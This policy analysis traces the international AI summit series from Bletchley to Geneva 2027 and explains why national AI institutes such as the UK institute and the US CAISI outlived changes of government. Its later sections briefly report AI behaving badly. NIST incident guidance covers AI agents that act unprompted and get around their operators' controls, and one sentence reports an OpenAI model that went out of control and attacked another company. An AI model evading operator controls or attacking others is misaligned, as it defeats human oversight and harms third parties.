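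This time the United States signed, along with 91 countries and international organisations. China, the EU and all the other G7 members also signed, which brought Britain back too. The Delhi Declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI through wide adoption. It includes safety as a condition for that, because "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" builds the trust that adoption needs. Several of the discussions covered testing and evaluation, but these were no longer the main theme.

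On the scale of outcomes in the first section, the series is active with a changed mandate. The gaps between summits have grown from between six and seven months to almost nine and then twelve, and the next will be sixteen. A strict one-year rule would class the series as dormant from February to June 2027, even though the Swiss government would be preparing the venue during that time. Counting by calendar year is more sensible and classes the series as active, with one summit in every year from 2023 to 2027.

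### How one host hands over to the next

No rule determines who hosts. Velasco and colleagues call the process ad hoc, and the Swiss case shows how it works in practice.

A government volunteers to host a summit, then prepares for it with the previous host. On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, said it would like to hold a summit in Geneva in 2027. It told two ministries to start preparing and to work with India, the host before it, according to the Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The ministries had finished their preparations by 28 January 2026, but the government left the final decision to the meeting in New Delhi, according to the Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026).

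On 19 February, Swiss President Guy Parmelin told heads of state and ministers that Switzerland was ready to host the 2027 summit and that the UAE would follow in 2028 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). In August the Swiss government chose the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of coordination.

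Successive hosts also overlap. Britain helped South Korea run the second summit. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, co-chaired the Paris summit a year before he hosted his own. The UAE will co-chair the Geneva summit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). These pairings do some of a secretariat's work, since at least a few officials at each summit have worked on another one or are about to.

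The host pays for the summit, so no other government has to approve a shared budget first. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs. That is less than the US centre's budget for a single year, and the trade magazine Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls it rather small. NDTV Profit's *Switzerland To Host 2027 Edition Of AI Global Summit* (2026) reports that the money comes from the existing federal budget and from third parties. The government has promised that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. For a rich country, this is a cheap way to bring dozens of leaders to one of its cities.

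Each new host inherits a known event with a place in leaders' diaries, a set of earlier declarations, contacts, and a scientific report that others write, but no staff, money, fixed agenda, or official record of which promises governments and companies have kept. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that participants from Asia at a consultation on the Geneva summit asked whether anyone would track progress on earlier commitments and carry them forward. Partnership on AI has since offered, in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), to do the tracking itself and to hold regular calls to advise the Swiss hosts, although no government has to answer to the organization.

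Each host takes on few obligations from the last, which is bad for follow-up but probably makes hosts easier to find. France did not have to defend or enforce what Britain had negotiated, and Switzerland can drop whatever it dislikes in the Delhi Declaration without breaking any rule.

### Does the prestige of hosting pull the agenda away from safety?

A common explanation is that governments want the prestige of hosting. This keeps them volunteering to host, and it also tempts each host to replace the awkward subject of safety with one that makes the country look good.

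The first half of this explanation has good support. In *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*, digitalswitzerland, the umbrella group for the country's digital sector, expects the summit to strengthen the standing of "International Geneva", the city's cluster of international organisations. Switzerland Global Enterprise, the export promotion agency, presents it as a chance to position the country as a research and innovation hub. The Emirati announcement, carried by Al Jundi (2026), refers to the UAE's growing global leadership. India used its summit to display its own AI strategy and its young engineers. Promotional language like this is weak evidence on its own, because hosts of any event use it. But two governments have also committed themselves well in advance to an event that they must largely pay for, which fits the explanation.

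Countries host summits for influence as well as prestige. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that Parmelin urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers do not control AI governance, and that he said the Geneva summit would focus on international law. For a country without a leading AI company, a summit is one of the few ways to shape the discussion.

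The second half of the explanation is less secure. Velasco and colleagues did find that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. The summits' names are consistent with this, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets the change from "safety" to "action" as a move towards AI adoption. The timing also suggests that France was not merely giving way to the new American administration, since the Oxford memo had already described the several tracks of the French programme in January 2025, before Vance spoke. However, the late removal of the safety panels could have been due to either France's own priorities or deference to that administration.

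However, the same change happened outside the AI summits. In 2023 the G7 produced the first code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In June 2025 its leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity" that mostly left out the governance of the most capable models. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, treat this as part of a global turn towards innovation and competition. The G7 has rotating hosts too, so it isn't a clean comparison, but France and India cannot have caused the change there.

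The guest list is another possible explanation. Before the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. When a summit grows from 28 governments to more than 90, its participants will therefore talk more about access and development, whoever chairs it. The host still matters because it decides how many to invite.

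A host's pursuit of prestige does not always work against safety. Britain's Sunak sought prestige at Bletchley as much as any later host, and he sought it through safety. Host leaders seem to steer the agenda towards whatever they want their country to be known for, which was safety in 2023 and adoption in 2025 and 2026. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists prosperity for all as one priority and trustworthy, responsible and safe use as the other. The second priority would be hard to explain if prestige always worked against safety, although "safe use" can mean much less than the control of dangerous models.

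### Was the broader agenda a loss?

Critics immediately said that the Paris summit took AI's risks too lightly. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the organisers "pivoted to boosterism" when they should have faced the prospect of artificial general intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the summits' scientific report, warned in Paris that leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously.

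A more practical argument for keeping the summits focused on advanced AI is that other bodies already cover AI in general. The OECD, the G7, the G20 and the UN all discuss it, but Velasco and colleagues point out that in early 2025 none of them was devoted to the most capable systems. A summit series that takes up the future of work and culture loses the one thing that set it apart. It also draws in many more companies, which bring older disputes such as the regulation of social media. The results so far fit this argument. The first two summits produced the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI, the company commitments and the scientific report, and Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of the first summit. Nothing from Paris or New Delhi binds developers of advanced AI even as much as those company commitments do.

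Defenders of the wider agenda base their case on who attended. Most countries do not build advanced models, so a meeting about the dangers of other people's products gives them little reason to send a president. Brookings says the summits moved from safety to adoption because much of the world wants to take part in AI and fears that regulation and cost will shut it out. As the previous section showed, older formal organisations have tended to last longer when they had more members. A small group would also have looked like a few rich countries deciding for everyone else.

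The return of the United States in 2026 is the best evidence for this view, but breadth alone does not explain it, because the Paris agenda was also broad and the United States and Britain still refused to sign the text. The Delhi Declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, which suited the American administration. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi that it "totally" rejects the global governance of AI. The United States gave up nothing by signing, and Kratsios used the summit to promote American chips, cloud services and models to countries that want more control over their own AI.

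Informality also helped. The United States and Britain attended the Paris summit but declined to sign its text, then signed the next one a year later without having to withdraw or apply to rejoin. In a treaty organisation, such a quarrel can end in a formal exit, with notice periods and unpaid dues. Here it only left two names missing from the Paris text. The broader agenda and softer texts have probably helped the series survive, but they have done much less for the purpose Britain founded it to serve.

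### The Oxford plan for a sturdier series

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo in the month before the Paris summit, when they could foresee that the series would grow and drift from its original subject. The group included Bengio and Duncan Snidal, who co-wrote the definition of informal bodies in the first section, and organisers of earlier summits took part in its workshop. Their plan tries to keep the summits focused on that narrow subject while retaining a wide audience.

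The memo proposes dividing each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. Members would qualify by criteria such as technical capability, expert talent or authority over leading developers. The memo suggests the EU and fifteen countries, including China, India, the UAE and the United States. The main AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and cover uses of AI in the public interest. A committee of Track 1 members would maintain a multi-year plan, and the host would set Track 2's agenda.

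The memo considers three levels of staffing. The host could do everything with a small working group, as in the G7. Alternatively, an independent secretariat within an international organisation could track every commitment. This would provide the most continuity but require money and long negotiations, and the choice of organisation could cause distrust (China, for instance, does not belong to the OECD). Velasco and colleagues chose the middle option, a small permanent unit that would work alongside a team appointed by each host and expand only if the need grew. They also wanted the previous, current and next hosts to work together in an arrangement known as a troika.

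They acknowledged a weak point, because they believed sustained political will matters more than any design and that too many rules could destroy it. A host that cannot shape its own summit has less reason to hold one. Institutions also usually come before the meetings, as the UN climate convention and its secretariat came before the annual climate conferences. The AI summits started first, so their participants would have to agree to add institutions to a meeting that already runs without them.

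Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues updated the memo in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026). They found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. They argue that this limits its long-term effect on policy, and they repeat the case for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings. The comparison below sets the main proposals against what governments have announced since.

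| Proposal of January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Name hosts two years ahead | Mostly adopted: the UAE had about two years' notice, Switzerland sixteen months |
| Let Track 1 countries choose among bids, with regional rotation | Not adopted; governments volunteer, though Europe and Asia have in fact alternated |
| Have three successive hosts work together | Partly adopted: hosts cooperate in pairs |
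| Keep a small permanent secretariat | Not adopted |
| Separate advanced AI from wider topics in two tracks | Not adopted |
| Agree a plan for several years | Not adopted; each host sets its own theme |
| Meet every year, with technical meetings in between | Not adopted: the gap has grown to sixteen months, and the update still calls for technical meetings |
| Coordinate with the UN | Partly adopted: the Geneva summit will run back to back with a UN agency's AI conference |

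Governments adopted the parts that two willing hosts could arrange between themselves. They left out everything that would require a host to share control or other governments to pay. One would expect this if hosts value the summit mainly for the freedom it gives them.

The memo's rejected rule that only Track 1 members could bid to host might have done harm, because Switzerland is not among the sixteen members the memo suggests. The members could have added it, but a series that depends on volunteer hosts is safer with a large pool of them, and a neutral country with long experience of international conferences is a useful candidate. The proposal for a small secretariat carries less of this risk because it would not affect the choice of host. It would also give somebody the job of recording what earlier summits agreed.

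### A scientific report with its own staff

The International AI Safety Report is the one product of the summits that has such a staff. The Bletchley summit commissioned it, with Bengio as chair, to summarise what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit and a full edition for Paris. Britain released the next edition shortly before the New Delhi summit, where Bengio presented it. Its subjects include AI agents, the evaluation of models, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to apply certain safeguards once a model reaches a given level of danger. Brookings found it clear about the gaps in the evidence and about how immature many tests still are.

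The report is organised more like a research institute than a summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a chair, an expert advisory panel, and a secretariat at the UK institute. Two advisers, from the KIRA Center and the Quebec institute Mila, helped Bengio plan the edition from February to July 2025 and then became consultants to the writing team. So planning began in the same month as the Paris summit, whose organisers had just moved the previous edition to a side event. Because the staff work at a national institute, Britain pays for them, rather than whichever country hosts the next summit.

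This arrangement explains how the report survived the Paris summit intact. The French hosts could take it off the main programme and leave it out of the final text, but they did not employ the people who wrote it. The report is in effect the small permanent part that the summit series otherwise lacks. Its survival fits the older finding that bodies with staff are harder to end, though here too the staff may only reflect their funder's support. The report also depends on one government and, to a large extent, on one well-known chair. If Britain lost interest, the next summit host would have no obligation to save the report and no budget to do so.

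### Rivals at the United Nations

Bengio now has a second report to produce, because he and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel, whose 40 members come from all five UN regions, presented its first annual report to the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence.

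The panel's work overlaps heavily with the summits' own report. At a private meeting of experts that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants saw the two as largely agreeing on the risks. The panel therefore supports the summits' work by giving cautious governments a second source for the same conclusion, but it could also replace part of that work. A British minister looking for savings might reasonably ask why the country should staff one scientific assessment when the UN publishes another, under one of the same chairs and with a mandate from every member state. If the panel absorbed the summit report, the report's work would continue, but no longer under a separate body.

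The Global Dialogue resembles the summits more closely. All 193 UN member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society, and the agenda covered opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the priorities, according to the think tank IISD. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' summary puts more weight on development, with repeated calls for investment in computing power, data and skills.

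So far the Dialogue has not drawn powerful governments away from the summits. The United States sent its vice president to Paris and the head of the White House science office to New Delhi, but only a senior adviser from that office to the UN meeting. Switzerland treats the Dialogue and the summits as partners. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of the 2027 summit, spoke at the Dialogue and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The same week he announced the summit's dates at AI for Good, the UN telecommunications agency's annual conference. He said Switzerland wanted stable and effective processes for international dialogue on AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

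The second session of the Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the summit in Geneva, and small foreign ministries may not send senior people to both. After that, the informal summit series has a more secure future than the Dialogue, despite its weaker legal standing. The scientific panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. The summits have no legal mandate that could run out, and they have a host for 2028.

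China is building a more direct alternative. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. It would be a formal organisation, which the summits have avoided becoming. No Western country joined, and participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it offered few clear commitments. China has also stayed in the summit series, signing the Delhi Declaration five months before the agreement.

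The summits and the UN bodies share nearly all of their participants. Reinsberg found that, under this condition, having overlapping tasks was associated with survival among formal organisations, but this may not hold for informal meetings.

### Britain's plans for the G20

The summit series may face its most serious competition over safety from Britain, the country that started it. In November 2025, Britain announced that it would host the G20 in 2027, with the stated aims of growth, stability and fair trade. The UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* does not mention AI. Ten months later, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that AI would be "at the heart" of the presidency and that Britain would seek a single set of global principles and standards for safe development, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its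 G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026).

Burnham gave details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. He cited a letter from the UK institute, whose staff believe, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes it). He wants the G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists its four principles:

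- people keep control of AI systems and can intervene;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
- independent experts check how companies manage those risks;
- the public shares in the benefits.

The first three are close to the original subject of the Bletchley summit. Britain is taking that subject to the G20, whose leaders have held summits since the 2008 financial crisis and which includes both the United States and China. The G20 is smaller than the group that met in New Delhi, but its membership is based on the size of a country's economy rather than its strength in AI, so Singapore is not a member.

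The plan may achieve little. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes a British government caught between an American administration that resists international regulation and companies whose warnings are getting darker. British officials hope to start with technical standards that the companies could largely enforce themselves. They would leave any formal agreement on regulation for later, since the United States or China would probably oppose it. One MP from Burnham's own party said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted. The timetable is also a problem, because Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, and the G20 leaders will not meet under his chairmanship before then.

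A success at the G20 summit in Manchester would revive the AI summit series' safety agenda, but it would also weaken the series' claim to be the only forum that concentrates on the most capable systems. The schedule allows the two forums to cooperate. Government negotiators usually settle the outline of a G20 agreement by about March, and if the Swiss hosts agreed, Britain could use the Geneva summit in June to test its principles on a wider group, including companies, five months before the G20 leaders decide. Switzerland and the UAE, the next two hosts of the series, have good reason to keep a summit of their own because neither belongs to the G20 and both would join the Manchester talks only as guests.

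## Why have national AI institutes outlived the governments that created them?

New leaders often close small offices that they associate with a defeated rival, but these institutes have survived. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which lost power in July 2024, created the UK institute whose letter Burnham cited to Parliament. Donald Trump kept the US centre, which dates from Joe Biden's presidency. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 under President Yoon Suk Yeol, and the country stayed in the Network after Lee Jae-myung, from the opposition, replaced him in June 2025.

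Other institutes have faced less political change. Canada and Japan have changed prime ministers but not the main governing party, and one party has run Singapore since 1959. The European Commission kept the same president when its new term began in December 2024. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Britain and the United States, with much more from the United States.

### Legal basis, parent bodies and money

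The 2024 figures in this table come from Araujo and colleagues. The later British figure is calculated from a November 2026 Associated Press report that the US centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British budget.

| Institute | Parent body | Legal basis | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Science and technology ministry | Decision by ministers, without an act of Parliament | £100 million until 2030 (as of 2024); about $80 million a year by late 2026 |
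| US centre | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Decision by the executive, without a statute | $10 million a year |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act, an EU law | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Japan | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Government decision | Unclear |
| Singapore | An existing research centre | Government designation | $37 million in 2022 to set up the centre |
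| Canada | Industry ministry | Government decision | C$50 million |

The AI Office has the strongest legal basis, because the EU's member governments and the European Parliament would have to amend the AI Act to remove its duties. The law protects the office's work more than the office itself, since the Commission could rearrange its departments and still enforce the act. The office's AI safety unit does much of what a national institute does.

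By contrast, Singapore's Digital Trust Centre already existed when the government made it the country's AI safety institute in May 2024, so the government could withdraw that role and leave the centre open. If the centre is still open in ten years, that will be weak evidence that AI safety institutes last. Japan's institute began a few months after the country had led the G7's work on AI rules. Both it and Canada's institute have stayed in the Network under later prime ministers.

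### Britain's new name and larger budget

The British body had four names in less than two years. Sunak's government set it up in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and he ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech.

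Kyle's change narrowed the institute's public purpose, but its staff still study more than crime and weapons, as their letter to Burnham about human control of AI shows.

The UK institute's budget seems to have grown considerably. If the £100 million of 2024 was meant to last about seven years, it came to about £14 million a year. A budget of $80 million is about £60 million, or four times as much. The two figures may not count the same things, but a government that wanted the institute to fade would hardly have let its budget grow so much. As of 2024, the institute employed dozens of researchers, including several of the field's best-known specialists, while the US centre had around a dozen staff in all.

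Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. Britain relies on the voluntary access that companies promised at Bletchley, so a 2026 dispute over access to American models was awkward for it.

### The American centre under Biden and Trump

Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, an instruction to federal agencies that the next president could revoke alone. NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute the following month. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

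Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. Companies no longer had to share safety data on advanced systems with the government, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) recounts. The institute stayed open, since revoking the order did not abolish an office that NIST had already set up, and the agreements with the two developers were voluntary. It then went more than four months without a published replacement for the order.

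The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued on 3 June 2025, presents the change to the US AI Safety Institute as a reform into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, yet most of the work he assigned to the centre was about national security. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for hostile foreign influence in other countries' AI systems, and resist foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

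The centre has since been renamed but has kept the tasks it was assigned in 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page, lists them in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". It also names the centre as the US government's main point of contact for AI companies that want to test their systems or do joint research.

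On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two agreements from 2024 to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, a policy document of July 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out how the arrangement works:

- The centre tests models before release and can test them again afterwards.
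- Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model is able to do when nothing holds it back.
- Experts from other agencies can join in, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that the centre convenes.
- Tests can take place on classified systems.

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many took place under each president, so the total cannot show whether testing sped up or slowed after Trump took office.

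A scare over one model partly explains the timing of the new agreements. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Mythos to the public because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, and the White House began to consider a formal review of new models (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the centre had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies it was supposed to check. In early June Trump signed an order asking developers for early access to their models.

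The centre's leadership has changed far more than its tasks. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In October the White House planned to move three senior officials out of the centre and have them report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relies on the news site The Information, adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

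### What Trump's officials kept and dropped

| Feature | Under Biden | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST | NIST, with some staff reporting informally to the White House |
| Budget | $10 million a year | The same |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with two developers | Voluntary agreements with five |
| Companies' duty to share safety data | In Biden's executive order | Revoked |
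| Subjects of tests | Mainly cyber, chemical and biological misuse | The same, plus the abilities and security flaws of foreign systems |
| International role | Cooperation on AI safety; first chair of the Network | Opposing burdensome foreign rules and promoting American standards; still in the Network |
| Reports on particular models | Published | Stopped by August 2026 |

The testing survived almost intact, but the administration removed the word "safety" and the legal duty on companies. It also reversed much of the centre's diplomatic purpose. The centre had helped other governments build up their own institutes, and the administration has now told it to guard American firms against those governments' rules.

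The halt in publication is only partial. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre no longer released its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, but its website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in June. General guidance has continued. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the centre wrote with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, dates from October. NIST has also invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system.

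The October guidance shows that the centre's name is a poor guide to its work. The centre no longer has "safety" in its title, but the guidance gives developers ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets around its operator's controls. Companies should be able to detect such behaviour, shut it down, keep the evidence and notify the government. Loss of control over AI was among the central worries when Britain and the United States founded their institutes, and it has returned in this document on cybersecurity.

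On the scale in the first section, the US centre is active with a changed mandate. If the White House takes over more of its staff and decisions, "partly absorbed" would describe it better, even if its budget stays in the Commerce Department.

### Has Congress given the centre a basis in law?

As of 24 November 2026, it had not. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill that would do so before the new Democratic majority takes its seats on 3 January 2027.

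In American law, an authorising act establishes an office and defines its duties, while a separate appropriation funds it. The centre has no authorising act of its own but received money in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Legislators from both parties have tried to establish the centre in law since 2024, when a Senate committee approved an early version of the bill by voice vote. Two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced it on 26 February 2026 (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes its contents). In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft in June that proposed giving the centre $100 million a year for three years (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI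 Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

They then split the draft into eleven bills. The bill on the centre, which included $20 million a year, passed the House science committee unanimously on 25 June. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the increase.

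The bill has been delayed despite broad agreement, perhaps partly because of the other legislation it is tied to. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that Obernolte was considering whether to recombine them for a vote in December. The original draft also stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, initially for three years, and that provision attracted the most opposition. Recombining the bills could tie the office, which is popular, to that provision.

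A statute would prevent a Commerce Secretary from closing the centre by announcement. It would not guarantee funding, since Congress can appropriate less than it authorises, and it would not necessarily stop a president from directing the staff. The name in the House bill, Center for AI Standards and Innovation, might also be awkward, because Trump has told agencies to avoid the term "artificial intelligence" "to the maximum extent permitted by law", according to his order as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

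### A consortium that went quiet

NIST announced a consortium alongside the institute in February 2024 to let outsiders contribute to standards for measuring AI safety. It grew from about 200 members to about 280, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profits and state and local governments. FedScoop could find no public record of its meetings, goals or achievements (*NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

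The consortium then reappeared on 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from its title, and widened its scope to include innovation and the adoption of American AI. The AI Action Plan of 2025 had recommended using it to develop the science of AI measurement with industry. One of its six task groups deals with chemical and biological security and another with bias and the limitations of generative AI, so some of the older concerns remain.

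The consortium was apparently dormant, but the evidence is not enough to be sure. NIST said the consortium would continue some of its previous work, which suggests it had done some. A group that meets without publishing minutes looks the same from outside as one that has stopped meeting. Attendance lists and drafts from 2024 and 2025 would show whether the consortium was active.

Reviving the consortium took little effort in either case. MeriTalk reports that existing members did not have to reapply and only had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. NIST began reviewing new applicants in June and expects to do so about twice a year. The case fits Gray's point that dormancy can be useful, since NIST would have needed months to recruit 280 organisations from scratch. But because the revival was so easy, it is weak evidence of commitment, and the consortium could go dormant again just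 as easily.

### Why governments kept them

Legal protection explains very little. The UK institute and the US centre both survived a change of government without a statute of their own, while the AI Office, which has strong legal protection, has not yet been tested by a hostile government. The law may have helped indirectly. Congress gave NIST duties on AI in 2020, so the agency would have had to continue some related work even if Lutnick had closed the centre. Legal advice from the spring of 2025 warning him that closure required an act of Congress would support the legal explanation, but the efforts to pass a statute suggest that no such barrier existed. Obernolte argues in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* that without a statute, each new administration might start a new agency.

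The difficulty of replacing staff explains the survival of the British institute better than that of the American one. Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that testers can easily earn more in the private sector and that the government struggles to recruit them. A minister who closed the UK institute would break up a team that took years to assemble. But the American administration has not treated its own team as hard to replace. It fired one director within days, lost another within months and left the budget flat while staff departed. Its plan to bring three senior officials into the White House suggests that it values certain people, though perhaps more than the centre they work for.

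The US centre also survived the change of president with far fewer than the 50 staff associated with longer survival among older intergovernmental organisations, though a national office is only loosely comparable. Showing that expertise saved the centre would require a staffing review from early 2025 that listed tests no other agency could run, or offers to keep particular scientists that officials weighed against the cost of closing it.

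National security is the best-supported explanation for the centre's survival. It dominates the tasks that Lutnick assigned, the title of the 2026 agreements and the arrangements for classified tests. The centre has also evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, which gives an administration preoccupied with China a reason to value it. Biden's officials had already set up the TRAINS Taskforce for security work in November 2024, so the Trump administration inherited a useful tool.

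The alarm over Mythos, however, came ten months after Lutnick decided to keep the centre, so it cannot have caused that decision. Kratsios's testimony suggests that the reasons for supporting the centre changed over time. In January 2026 he told Congress that it should focus on standards, because they help the technology spread. In July he spoke of the need to hire people to test models. This was after Mythos, and in the same week that OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked another company. Security may explain the centre's growing importance in 2026 better than it explains its survival in 2025.

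Usefulness for security also doesn't explain why this office should do the work. The National Security Agency has its own AI security centre, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted private firms that evaluate models. The US centre could lose classified testing to the NSA and the rest to private firms. It may have kept this work because companies like having a single civilian contact. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and Microsoft has praised its technical and security expertise. Researchers could test these explanations by looking for requests from security agencies or developers, written before June 2025, that asked Lutnick to keep the centre, and for any reply in which he gave those requests as his reason.

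These changes were possible because the institutes' mandates were easy to rewrite. Lutnick redirected the centre with a press statement, the centre renegotiated its agreements with developers, and NIST changed the consortium with an amendment. Kyle needed no vote in Parliament to turn a safety institute into a security institute. An incoming minister could take credit for a reform and still keep the staff, contacts and equipment. If a detailed statute had governed the institute, the minister might have had to either defend a rival's programme or ask the legislature to repeal it.

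Still, a loose mandate only makes an office easier to keep. It doesn't give anyone a reason to keep it, and it would also have let Lutnick close the centre quickly. Most likely, he had little to gain from closing it because it was cheap to run, had some security value, and he could easily change its purpose. An options paper from before 3 June 2025 would strongly support this explanation if it compared closure with a new mandate and recommended the new mandate because it was easier. If the paper never mentioned closure, the centre was probably in less danger than its supporters feared.

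For Britain, the most useful record would be the briefing that civil servants gave incoming Labour ministers in July 2024. Anything written after the decisions to keep the institutes is weaker evidence, because officials tend to justify what they have already kept. Such papers may take a long time to appear, because British departments normally transfer them to the National Archives after about twenty years, and American agencies can withhold internal advice from freedom-of-information requests for twenty-five.

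## What keeps the network of institutes and its joint tests going?

A single minister in London or Washington can redirect that country's institute, but the Network belongs to ten governments, none of which has to keep it going. Its members have still met about twice a year since November 2024, and they have held three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run the same tests on the same AI models.

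### From San Francisco to Seoul

The Network began as an American project. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, announced it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*. The Commerce and State Departments hosted its launch in San Francisco that November. At the launch, Raimondo said it would not be smart to advance AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences, TIME reported.

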